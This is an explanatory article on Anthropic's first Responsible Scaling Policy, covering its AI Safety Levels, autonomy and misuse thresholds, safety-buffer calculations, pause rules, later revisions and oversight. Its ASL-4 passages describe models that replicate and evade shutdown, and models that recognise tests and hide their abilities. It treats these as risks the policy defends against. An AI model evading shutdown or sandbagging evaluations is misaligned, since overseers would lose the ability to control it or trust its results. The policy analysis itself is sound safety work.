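# Anthropic's First Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and Its AI Safety Levels

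## Where the policy came from and what Anthropic wanted it to do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public commitment that sets conditions on how the company trains and releases its AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, adopted version 1.0 on 19 September 2023, before any other major AI company had published such a policy. The policy described a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safety and security measures matched to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Anthropic promised to pause scaling (making AI systems more capable, whether with more training compute or better algorithms) whenever the measures for the next level were not ready. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times, according to the version list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

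In 2023 Anthropic was a two-year-old public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. Its best model was Claude 2. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that Claude 2 did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The model sometimes produced dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but not reliably enough to add much to the danger. Anthropic did not know how much more scaling would change that, and saw a real risk that the next generation of models would.

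In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (November 2023), Anthropic's chief executive told governments that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year, which made general improvement predictable. It was much harder to predict when a model would gain a particular skill, such as constructing biological weapons. He compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, like supersonic speed. A developer can therefore finish training a dangerous model before anyone has built safeguards for it or even noticed the danger. Anthropic wrote the policy to decide in advance what to test for and what to do if a test came out badly.

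### The harms in scope

By catastrophic risk Anthropic meant the risk of large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The word "directly" leaves out broader social changes in which AI plays an indirect part; Anthropic called these important but outside the document's scope. It left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other work. (The figures have since gone. In the July 2026 text Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats.)

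Version 1.0 named two sources of such risk. The first is misuse, in which someone who intends great harm uses a model to help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is autonomy and replication, which could cause harm without anyone intending it. A model that can act on its own and copy itself might spread and, because methods for steering such systems are imperfect, act against the intentions of the people who built or used it.

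Anthropic also separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one. Deployment risks come from use. For example, a customer could get harmful help through a public interface, or a malicious employee could get it inside the company. Containment risks exist even if no customer ever uses the model. A thief could copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use them to produce weapons of mass destruction, or the model could escape during internal use.

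The distinction matters mostly for timing. A company can add refusals and filters shortly before release, but these are little help against a thief, who can retrain a stolen model to remove the refusals. Anthropic estimated that this would cost less than 1% of the original training. Security against theft therefore has to be ready before the dangerous model exists. For this reason, version 1.0 had containment measures, which governed when Anthropic could train a model, and separate deployment measures, which governed when anyone could use it.

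### ARC Evals, the White House and the biosafety levels

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from outside Anthropic, which credited it to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and later became METR. ARC Evals advised Anthropic on version 1.0 and published its own account of the idea on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic released the policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as a statement of which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections improve.

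A good RSP, in the group's view, has five components:

- limits: the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections: the measures the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risk
- evaluation: procedures that catch early warning signs of the limits
- response: readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot quickly catch up
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check and criticise, and for changes to the policy to happen openly and without haste

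METR used bioweapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols, its developer would need safeguards so reliable that no user could get that help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, until it has those safeguards. If its security is inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it can and develop no more such models until its security is sufficient. This example already contains the distinction Anthropic makes between deployment and containment. ARC Evals also studied a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation, and Anthropic consulted the group on its own tests for autonomy.

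The measures for existing models owed more to the voluntary safety commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. The safeguards that version 1.0 required for Claude 2 overlapped substantially with those commitments, so the policy mostly restated promises Anthropic had already made for such models. Its new requirements applied to models at the next safety level.

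Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A laboratory at biosafety level 1 works with microbes that do not make healthy people ill, while one at level 4 may handle the Ebola virus, with staff working behind airlocks in sealed suits. A laboratory may study a lethal virus if it has the right building and procedures. Anthropic likewise wrote that it wanted to enable the safe use of powerful models, which might bring great benefits, rather than prohibit their development.

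The biosafety analogy fails for the higher levels. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, so the people who write the rules know what they are containing, whereas the higher ASLs are for systems that nobody has built. Anthropic admitted this and described part of the scheme as "building the airplane while flying it". It defined the levels only up to ASL-3, one above Claude 2, and promised to define each further level before training models that required the level below it. Developers are also at a disadvantage because they have to test a model to find out what it can do, while microbiologists usually know which organism they are handling. Anthropic conceded that no test could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

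### How one company's promise was supposed to spread

Anthropic was open about wanting to influence more than its own conduct. Its reasoning began with the conditional pause, which gives a company a commercial reason to improve its security by barring it from training its next model until that security is good enough. In the launch announcement, Anthropic argued that the policy would reward solving safety problems because each solution would allow further scaling. During a pause, the company could also use its most powerful permitted models to develop the safeguards for the next level. Amodei told the summit that several teams, including security, had already needed to expand their hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. By his account, he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and written several drafts from scratch.

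Anthropic also wanted the policy to influence its rivals. If the other leading developers adopted the same standard, whoever solved the safety problems first would also be free to scale first, and competition would push companies towards caution. Anthropic called this a "race to the top". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in October 2023 that the company hoped competitors would embrace similar policies, according to *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* in the London newspaper City AM.

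After that, governments would act. Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. METR had sketched how voluntary policies might lead to regulation. Within a few months, more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned from running the tests. Eventually, lawmakers would have field-tested practices to draw on and experienced people to hire. METR expected voluntary commitments alone to be insufficient. It revised its wording on this point in October 2023, after readers worried that it would seem to be offering RSPs in place of regulation.

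The middle step was the least secure, because a company that pauses loses ground to rivals that keep going. ARC Evals recognized that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an exception. In some scenarios, a developer that had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might continue scaling if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception in version 1.0 was narrower and covered only an extreme emergency.

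Anthropic emphasised different things to different audiences. It wrote to customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products, and compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. This comparison made the policy look better than it was, because car makers test mostly for hazards they already understand. Six weeks later, Amodei told governments that AI differed from cars in this respect.

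Anthropic put more emphasis on pausing in its answers to the British government, which had asked AI companies about nine areas of safety practice. The answers appear in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), and Anthropic also sent them in a letter dated 5 October 2023. In the part on scaling, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Although a reader of the letter would have expected Anthropic to be prepared to stop, the two messages were compatible, because version 1.0 provided for customers to keep the models they already had during a pause.

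In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky gave a rather different account of what such policies were for. He had helped ARC Evals frame the idea in 2023, then joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, released that same month. He listed three original goals. The first was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, since falling short of a published standard would embarrass them. The second was to test practices that could inform regulation, and the third was to build more agreement about the risks of AI and the possible remedies.

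Much of this fits the public case of 2023. But Karnofsky added that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that he did not see better coordination between competing developers as a key purpose of RSPs. That is hard to reconcile with the emphasis of the letter to the British government, and it leaves less room for a race to the top as an aim of the policy. Karnofsky was giving his own view, in defence of a revision that removed the pause commitment, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the official announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) still included the race to the top among the original aims. It also said it had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would move other companies and governments to act.

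### How far others followed

OpenAI was the first large rival to publish something similar, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scores its models from low to critical in four areas of risk. It may deploy only those that score medium or below once safeguards are in place, and may develop further only those that score high or below. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figure as Anthropic's, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some influence is documented, but OpenAI credited the idea rather than Anthropic's version of it. It acknowledged other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", but linked those words to ARC Evals' post and did not name Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* likewise finds the framework close in structure to ARC Evals' outline. OpenAI's staff very probably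 had Anthropic's policy in mind, since it was then the only detailed policy of this type from a leading developer.

The case that Anthropic influenced Google DeepMind rests on the similarity of their policies. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model's capabilities would have required without improvements in technique, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic had chosen fourfold and three months. Google DeepMind also planned a safety buffer, and said it would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols, if safeguards were late. These similarities are close enough to suggest borrowing, but Google DeepMind attributed its approach to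 "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term for the first of nine practices in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. If Anthropic's ideas reached Google DeepMind, they may have come through the British government, whose source could equally have been ARC Evals.

Four days later, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the nearest the industry came to adopting Anthropic's conditional pause as a common standard, though it was voluntary and each company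 set its own thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

Outside observers give Anthropic's policy a good share of the credit for the similar policies that followed. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought it "likely a substantial catalyst" for the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Seoul documents, even though the commenter considered Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI in 2026, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and report that many modelled theirs on it.

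Lawmakers took longer. The EU's *Code of Practice*, which sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models, was finalised on 10 July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and its competitors' helped to inform all three, and Williams and Freund go further, calling the companies' frameworks a foundation for them. All three place a duty on frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is recognisably the kind of document that ARC Evals and Anthropic introduced. In Karnofsky's judgement, however, regulation had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or pauses under set conditions.

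In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic counted the spread of similar frameworks as a success but was largely disappointed in its hope for a wider consensus about risk. Tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened its case to outsiders, and governments had moved slowly. The problem that ARC Evals foresaw in 2023 also remained, even though other developers had adopted similar frameworks. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and says it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

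## What each AI Safety Level meant and required

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its existing models, and ASL-3. ASL-1 was for systems too weak to need any safeguards. The company offered only an early guess for ASL-4, which appears in the last row of the table.

| Level | Capabilities | Containment measures (before training or storing the model) | Deployment measures (before anyone uses it) |
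|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too weak or unreliable to matter in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Refusal training, usage policy, misuse detection, published descriptions of each model |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that makes theft costly for states; compartmentalization; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Expert red-teaming that finds no serious misuse; monitoring, 30-day logs, rapid fixes |
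| ASL-4 (a guess) | Main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, replication in the real world, or a massive boost to AI research | Theft prohibitively costly even for states | Automated detection of harm that can trigger a shutdown |

The measures are cumulative, so an ASL-3 model also needs everything in the ASL-2 row. Strictly speaking, an ASL is a set of measures, but Anthropic also used the term for models. An "ASL-3 model" is one whose capabilities require ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures. The two uses later caused confusion, because "defining ASL-4" could mean describing the dangerous capabilities or the protections against them.

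### Claude 2 and ASL-2

Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the dangerous information it provided either added little to what a search engine offers or was too unreliable to matter much. Anthropic had also tested a similar model for biological risks and worked with the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, on tests of autonomy. Both sets of tests put the model below ASL-3. Anthropic thought the same was probably true of other companies' leading models.

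For models at this level, Anthropic promised to give access to the weights only to staff whose jobs required it and to run a program for detecting insider threats. It also used a classifier, a separate AI model that flags harmful requests and answers.

### What would make a model ASL-3

A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do at least one of two things, either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training:

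- substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, by spreading dangerous capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack
- show early signs of being able to replicate autonomously

The further work could include fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples), software tools and better prompts, and Anthropic had to use the best methods it knew of. For a model that cost $100 million to train, for example, Anthropic would have had to count any dangerous ability it could bring out for less than another $1 million.

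Refusal training could not keep a model out of ASL-3, because a thief could almost certainly undo it within the 1% limit. Anthropic also applied the definition at every stage of training, so a model that was dangerous before its refusal training was an ASL-3 model even if the finished product refused every harmful request. The level depended on what the model knew and could do, and refusals mattered only later, when Anthropic had to decide whether it could safely deploy the model.

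Anthropic measured the risk of misuse against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI. Because that baseline could change, a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became more widely available. A rival's release of an equally dangerous language model was not a reason to lower the level, because companies could otherwise have used one another's recklessness to justify their own.

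### The autonomy test

Anthropic gave a number only for the second criterion. With advice from ARC Evals, it planned to test models on tasks that were simpler steps towards surviving and spreading on their own in the real world. Each task would take a competent but not world-class expert roughly 2–8 hours. Anthropic listed five computer tasks as placeholders and expected to change them substantially. They ranged from ordinary programming to retraining a small language model and simple hacking exercises.

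Before the test, Anthropic would train the model in general computer use, including on similar tasks, and train it to be helpful so that it did not refuse. During the test, no human could clarify the instructions. Each attempt had a computing budget of roughly $1,000, about the price of eight hours of an expert's time. The model had ten attempts at each task and passed the task if it succeeded once. It met the threshold if it passed at least half of the five tasks, which meant three.

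The rule was cautious, since three successes in fifty attempts were enough to meet the threshold, provided they came on three different tasks. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent. It would succeed at least once in ten tries, and so pass a task, about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93^10). If the same is true of all five tasks, it would have a 53% chance of passing at least three and meeting the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it expected that further work could easily turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one.

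Real tries are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail all ten for the same reason. This makes the rule somewhat less sensitive than this calculation suggests. The rule also required breadth, since a model that succeeded every time on two tasks and never on the other three would not have met the threshold. To catch faults in the test, Anthropic planned to have a person read the records of failed attempts. If the model was simply giving up early or repeating the same steps, the testers could adjust its software or training.

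The tasks also measured only what a model could do when nobody was trying to stop it. Anthropic noted that this limited the risk significantly, so a model that passed them would still be some way from posing a real danger.

### The misuse threshold

Anthropic had not set a numerical threshold for misuse, but it had a plan for researching the risk. In each field, it would first work out who might attempt which kind of attack, how, and with what consequences. It would then decide which new model abilities would raise that risk unacceptably. Finally, it would find measurable signs that a model had those abilities or would gain them with more scaling. Anthropic started with biological weapons, consulting biosecurity experts through a written report and a series of workshops, but did not publish its first results. It acknowledged disagreement about every part of the problem, including how high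 the risk already was.

Outsiders could compare a result on the autonomy test with a published rule, but Anthropic published no such rule for biological weapons, so outsiders had to trust its judgement on the risk it had chosen to study first. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed list of the abilities attackers lack could help them.

### The ASL-3 security and deployment measures

The main danger from an ASL-3 model was that someone would steal it and use it as a weapon. Anthropic thought such a model would be unlikely to escape by itself, get past even simple security measures, or survive for long in the real world. Before training one, Anthropic had to make theft unlikely to succeed for non-state attackers, such as criminal hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, and expensive for states. The non-state category excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

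The planned controls included letting staff work with the weights only through managed interfaces, requiring more than one person for sensitive actions, and setting up decoys to detect intruders. Anthropic based them on a forthcoming report by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic also promised compartmentalization, which limited access to the training methods to staff who needed to know them, because anyone who learned those methods might be able to build a dangerous model without stealing one.

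Before anyone inside or outside Anthropic could use an ASL-3 model, world-class experts had to try and fail to get help from it that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Their attempts had to cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic expected this to take many dozens of hours per topic. The safeguards stayed on during this red-teaming, so a model with dangerous knowledge could pass if its refusals and filters were good enough. Anthropic might also run experiments comparing how well similar groups did with and without access to the model.

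The red-teaming had to cover every form in which Anthropic offered the model. The company doubted that any ASL-3 model could pass if customers could download the weights or fine-tune it without supervision, so in practice ASL-3 largely ruled out open release. Red-teaming was the most demanding deployment measure because it required a particular result, while most of the others required only that Anthropic take some action. It still depended on judgement, since Anthropic did not specify how much help would count as "significant".

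Other measures dealt with attacks that the red-teaming had missed. Automated systems would monitor for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic or its customers would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Anthropic would apply the same measures to its own staff's use, and would also check for unexpected attempts by an AI system to act in the real world. If someone found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic would aim to fix it in, for example, half the time the catastrophe would take. Tiered access allowed exceptions for vetted users, such as giving a few cancer researchers biological capabilities that were too dangerous for general release.

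### The sketch of ASL-4

Anthropic warned that its ideas about the higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. It guessed that an ASL-4 model would surpass the best humans in some areas of concern, though not in all. Such a model would do at least one of the following:

- make AI the main threat to national security in some important field, for example hacking or bioweapons, where before it had only added to the threat (a related test was whether deploying the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths)
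- replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, unless people made a focused effort to stop it
- give a massive boost to a malicious AI development program that obtained its weights

Security would have to make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many Anthropic employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this to require new security research and several years of planning. Anthropic would also need an "affirmative case", meaning positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe on its own. Tests that found no problem would no longer be enough, because the model might be able to recognise them and hide its abilities. Outside auditors would help verify the measures.

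In its broadest promise to develop this sketch, Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". A more detailed version committed it to define ASL-4's dangerous capabilities, and the tests for their warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that this meant before it continued training past the point where a model triggered the ASL-3 tests. This version did not require Anthropic to settle the ASL-4 protections by then.

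### How the levels changed in 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic separated the two meanings of an ASL. It used "Capability Thresholds" for the dangerous abilities and "Required Safeguards" for the protections each ability required, while "ASL" referred only to protections. A model could therefore need stronger security without also needing stronger deployment measures, which the original levels had not allowed.

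The misuse threshold became more concrete, though Anthropic still published no pass mark. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or make CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic compared that help with what such people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

The autonomy threshold, the only numerical trigger in the first policy, lasted thirteen months. Anthropic no longer believed that the abilities it had first chosen needed ASL-3 protections, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. In its place, Anthropic set a new threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic acknowledged that by then it had already replaced the five placeholder tasks without updating the policy,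 though one could read version 1.0 as requiring an update. It considered the new tests a better measure of work that takes an expert 2–8 hours.

Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the security requirement. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. These are the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It thought the few employees who might be capable of theft did not change the risk much. This position is weaker than that of version 1.0, which required security before training mainly because of the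 risk that a single copy would be stolen.

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had started preparing them in anticipation of a model that might need them, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

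Anthropic's main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful CBRN information. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights, which offers some protection even against the insiders whom version 2.2 had excluded. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to detect.

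These deployment measures were narrower than those Anthropic had described in 2023, because they covered only CBRN weapons, while the original red-teaming requirement also included cyberattacks. But within that scope, Anthropic built most of what it had promised, and did so before it was certain that the model required it.

### What became of the ASL-4 promise

Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds when it published version 2.0, but it promised to assess any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deployment. Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, defined two. A model would cross the first, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, and the second, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Neither threshold corresponded to the autonomous replication in the 2023 sketch. Anthropic left the details of the ASL-4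 protections to a later update.

In the changelog for the same revision, Anthropic said it had decided "not to maintain" its original commitment to define evaluations for each level before developing models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter summary on Anthropic's policy page mentions the new commitment but not that Anthropic dropped the old one.

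The release of Opus 4 started a dispute that same day over whether it broke the promise. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online article in Obsolete, argued that it did, originally focusing on the lack of a public definition of ASL-4. The article's author disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic replied that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this reply but maintained that the promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which were still missing from the policy.

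Anthropic has a reasonable case. It had published ASL-4 thresholds before it released Opus 4, and it had concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 protections. Version 2.0 of the policy had replaced tests fixed in advance with a reasoned argument that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a fixed set of ASL-4 tests would not have fit.

Even so, the texts show that Anthropic kept only part of the promise. It defined the capabilities by the time it released Opus 4, though not necessarily before the training stage set as the original deadline. Less than two months before the first release it would have covered, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the evaluations. If "defining ASL-4" included defining the protections, Anthropic never did so.

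Version 3.0 (February 2026) made that permanent. Anthropic kept the ASLs only as a name for protections it maintains for existing models, and called fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". For each future threshold, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the safety of its systems. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

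The change most affected security against states. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from states. For the corresponding threshold in version 3.0, Anthropic commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends stronger security, roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, to the industry as a whole. Williams and Freund correctly note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, but ASL-4 security had never been among them. The July 2026 text keeps this arrangement, with Anthropic promising to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

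## The tests, the pause commitment and the rules for changing the policy

Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, so it needed to notice in time that a model was getting close. This is difficult because capabilities grow during a training run, and a serious test can take a long time, since the testers usually have to fine-tune the model first. In version 1.0, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of overshooting a threshold. To reduce that risk, it chose to test at fixed intervals and to make the tests trigger early.

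### The schedule and the safety buffer

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. Effective compute counts better techniques as well as computing power, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles the effective compute of the same hardware. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and software tools, which can make a finished model more capable.

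The tests were supposed to trigger well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic called the gap between those two points a safety buffer and aimed for 6x in effective compute, deliberately more than the 4x increase between tests.

Suppose that real danger begins at an effective compute of T. With a 6x buffer, the tests trigger at T/6. The worst case is a model that is just under T/6 when Anthropic tests it. The test does not trigger, and the model can grow fourfold before the next one, to 4T/6 or about 0.67T. It is then still below the danger point, and training can continue for another factor of 1.5 while the testers do their work. The result depends heavily on the true size of the buffer:

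| True buffer | Tests trigger at | Largest model before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0.17T | 0.67T |
| 4x | 0.25T | 1.00T |
| 3x | 0.33T | 1.33T |

If the buffer is only 3x, Anthropic could train a model with a third more effective compute than the danger point before any test triggers. The scheme is safe only if the buffer is larger than the interval between tests.

Better fine-tuning and tools also use up some of the buffer. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements raise effective compute about 3x a year, or 1.3x over three months. Combined with the fourfold growth, this would take the worst case from 0.67T to about 0.88T. Anthropic also estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, counting hardware, algorithms and these later improvements. At that pace, a 6x buffer covers about six months of progress.

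The buffer's weak point was that nobody knew the point at which a model would become dangerous. To set a 6x buffer, Anthropic had to predict how a model's test results would change with six times the effective compute, and what it would score at that point. Anthropic set the autonomy test's pass mark at half the tasks to provide the buffer, but gave no calculation linking that mark to 6x.

A test could also miss abilities the model already had, even if the testers used the best methods they knew for drawing them out. Tests in the middle of a training run were less reliable because the model had not yet been fully fine-tuned. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning for these tests and relied on the buffer to cover the rest. At higher safety levels, Anthropic thought it might test after every doubling of effective compute, which would keep the worst case at 0.33T with a 6x buffer.

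### What had to follow a triggered test

A triggered test did not always mean a pause. If Anthropic already had the containment measures for the next level, it only had to make sure they were active before it continued training. Otherwise, it had to pause training and analyse how dangerous the model really was. What it did next depended on the answer:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
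- If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then investigate the failure and change the policy to make another one less likely.

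Anthropic had the most discretion when it judged a test too cautious, since its staff would be overruling a warning from their own test. The main check was the board, which had to approve the new tests because they counted as a change to the policy.

A pause for a model close to the next level had no maximum length and would last until the safeguards were ready. But because the containment measures were mostly about security, Anthropic could resume training once it had protected the weights, even if it was not yet ready to release the model. Anthropic regarded such a pause as normal. If the scheme worked, the company would sometimes train a model that just triggered the tests, then hold it there until the safeguards were ready.

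Anthropic might also discover after release that it had underestimated a model, for instance because someone had found a better way to draw out its abilities. If the model turned out to meet the test threshold, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. This rule was lenient and made sense only if the buffer was about as large as Anthropic hoped.

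Because a long pause would be expensive, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. It also promised to document and test its pause procedure, and to forecast internally before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level. It did not say how much money it would set aside or how long a pause it should be able to survive, so outsiders could not check whether it was prepared.

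### The shortfalls of the first year

When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. On its policy page, Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Two of Anthropic's departures from the policy were mostly procedural. It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved their quality. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy.

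The other two affected the safety argument itself. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or having it answer several times and keeping the best result, which can make a model look weaker than it is. In one field, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer's size. Without a known buffer, the schedule could not guarantee that a test would trigger in time.

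Anthropic was probably right that the immediate danger was small, since its 2024 models were not very capable by the policy's standards. It also deserves some credit for publishing failures that outsiders could hardly have found. But it responded to them partly by relaxing the rules. In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped requiring the 6x buffer and asked for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

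The longer interval would not have fit the original calculation. If fine-tuning and tools improve results by 3x a year, six months of progress adds a factor of about 1.7x, which would raise the worst case under a 6x buffer to 1.15T. After October 2024, safety depended more on the quality of the forecasts and on the people who judged them.

### Who oversaw the policy

Most of the oversight in version 1.0 was internal. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job was to make sure the company kept its commitments. The officer would report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter on progress, including any deficiencies, and would report substantial failures sooner. The board and the trust would also receive test results promptly.

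Anthropic promised to publish test results "where possible" after deploying a model, sometimes with a delay for safety reasons. This helped outsiders judge past decisions, but they would usually see the results too late to influence a release. Anthropic also had to give staff a way to report violations anonymously, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. Its contracts with companies that distribute its models would have to require the same or similar safety measures.

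Version 1.0 did not require an outside check that Anthropic was following the policy at ASL-2 or ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic added a roughly annual third-party review, limited to whether it had followed the main procedures. It also promised to protect staff who reported violations from retaliation, and to let complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board. The chief executive and the officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They had to inform the board and the trust before deploying the model, but did not need their approval.

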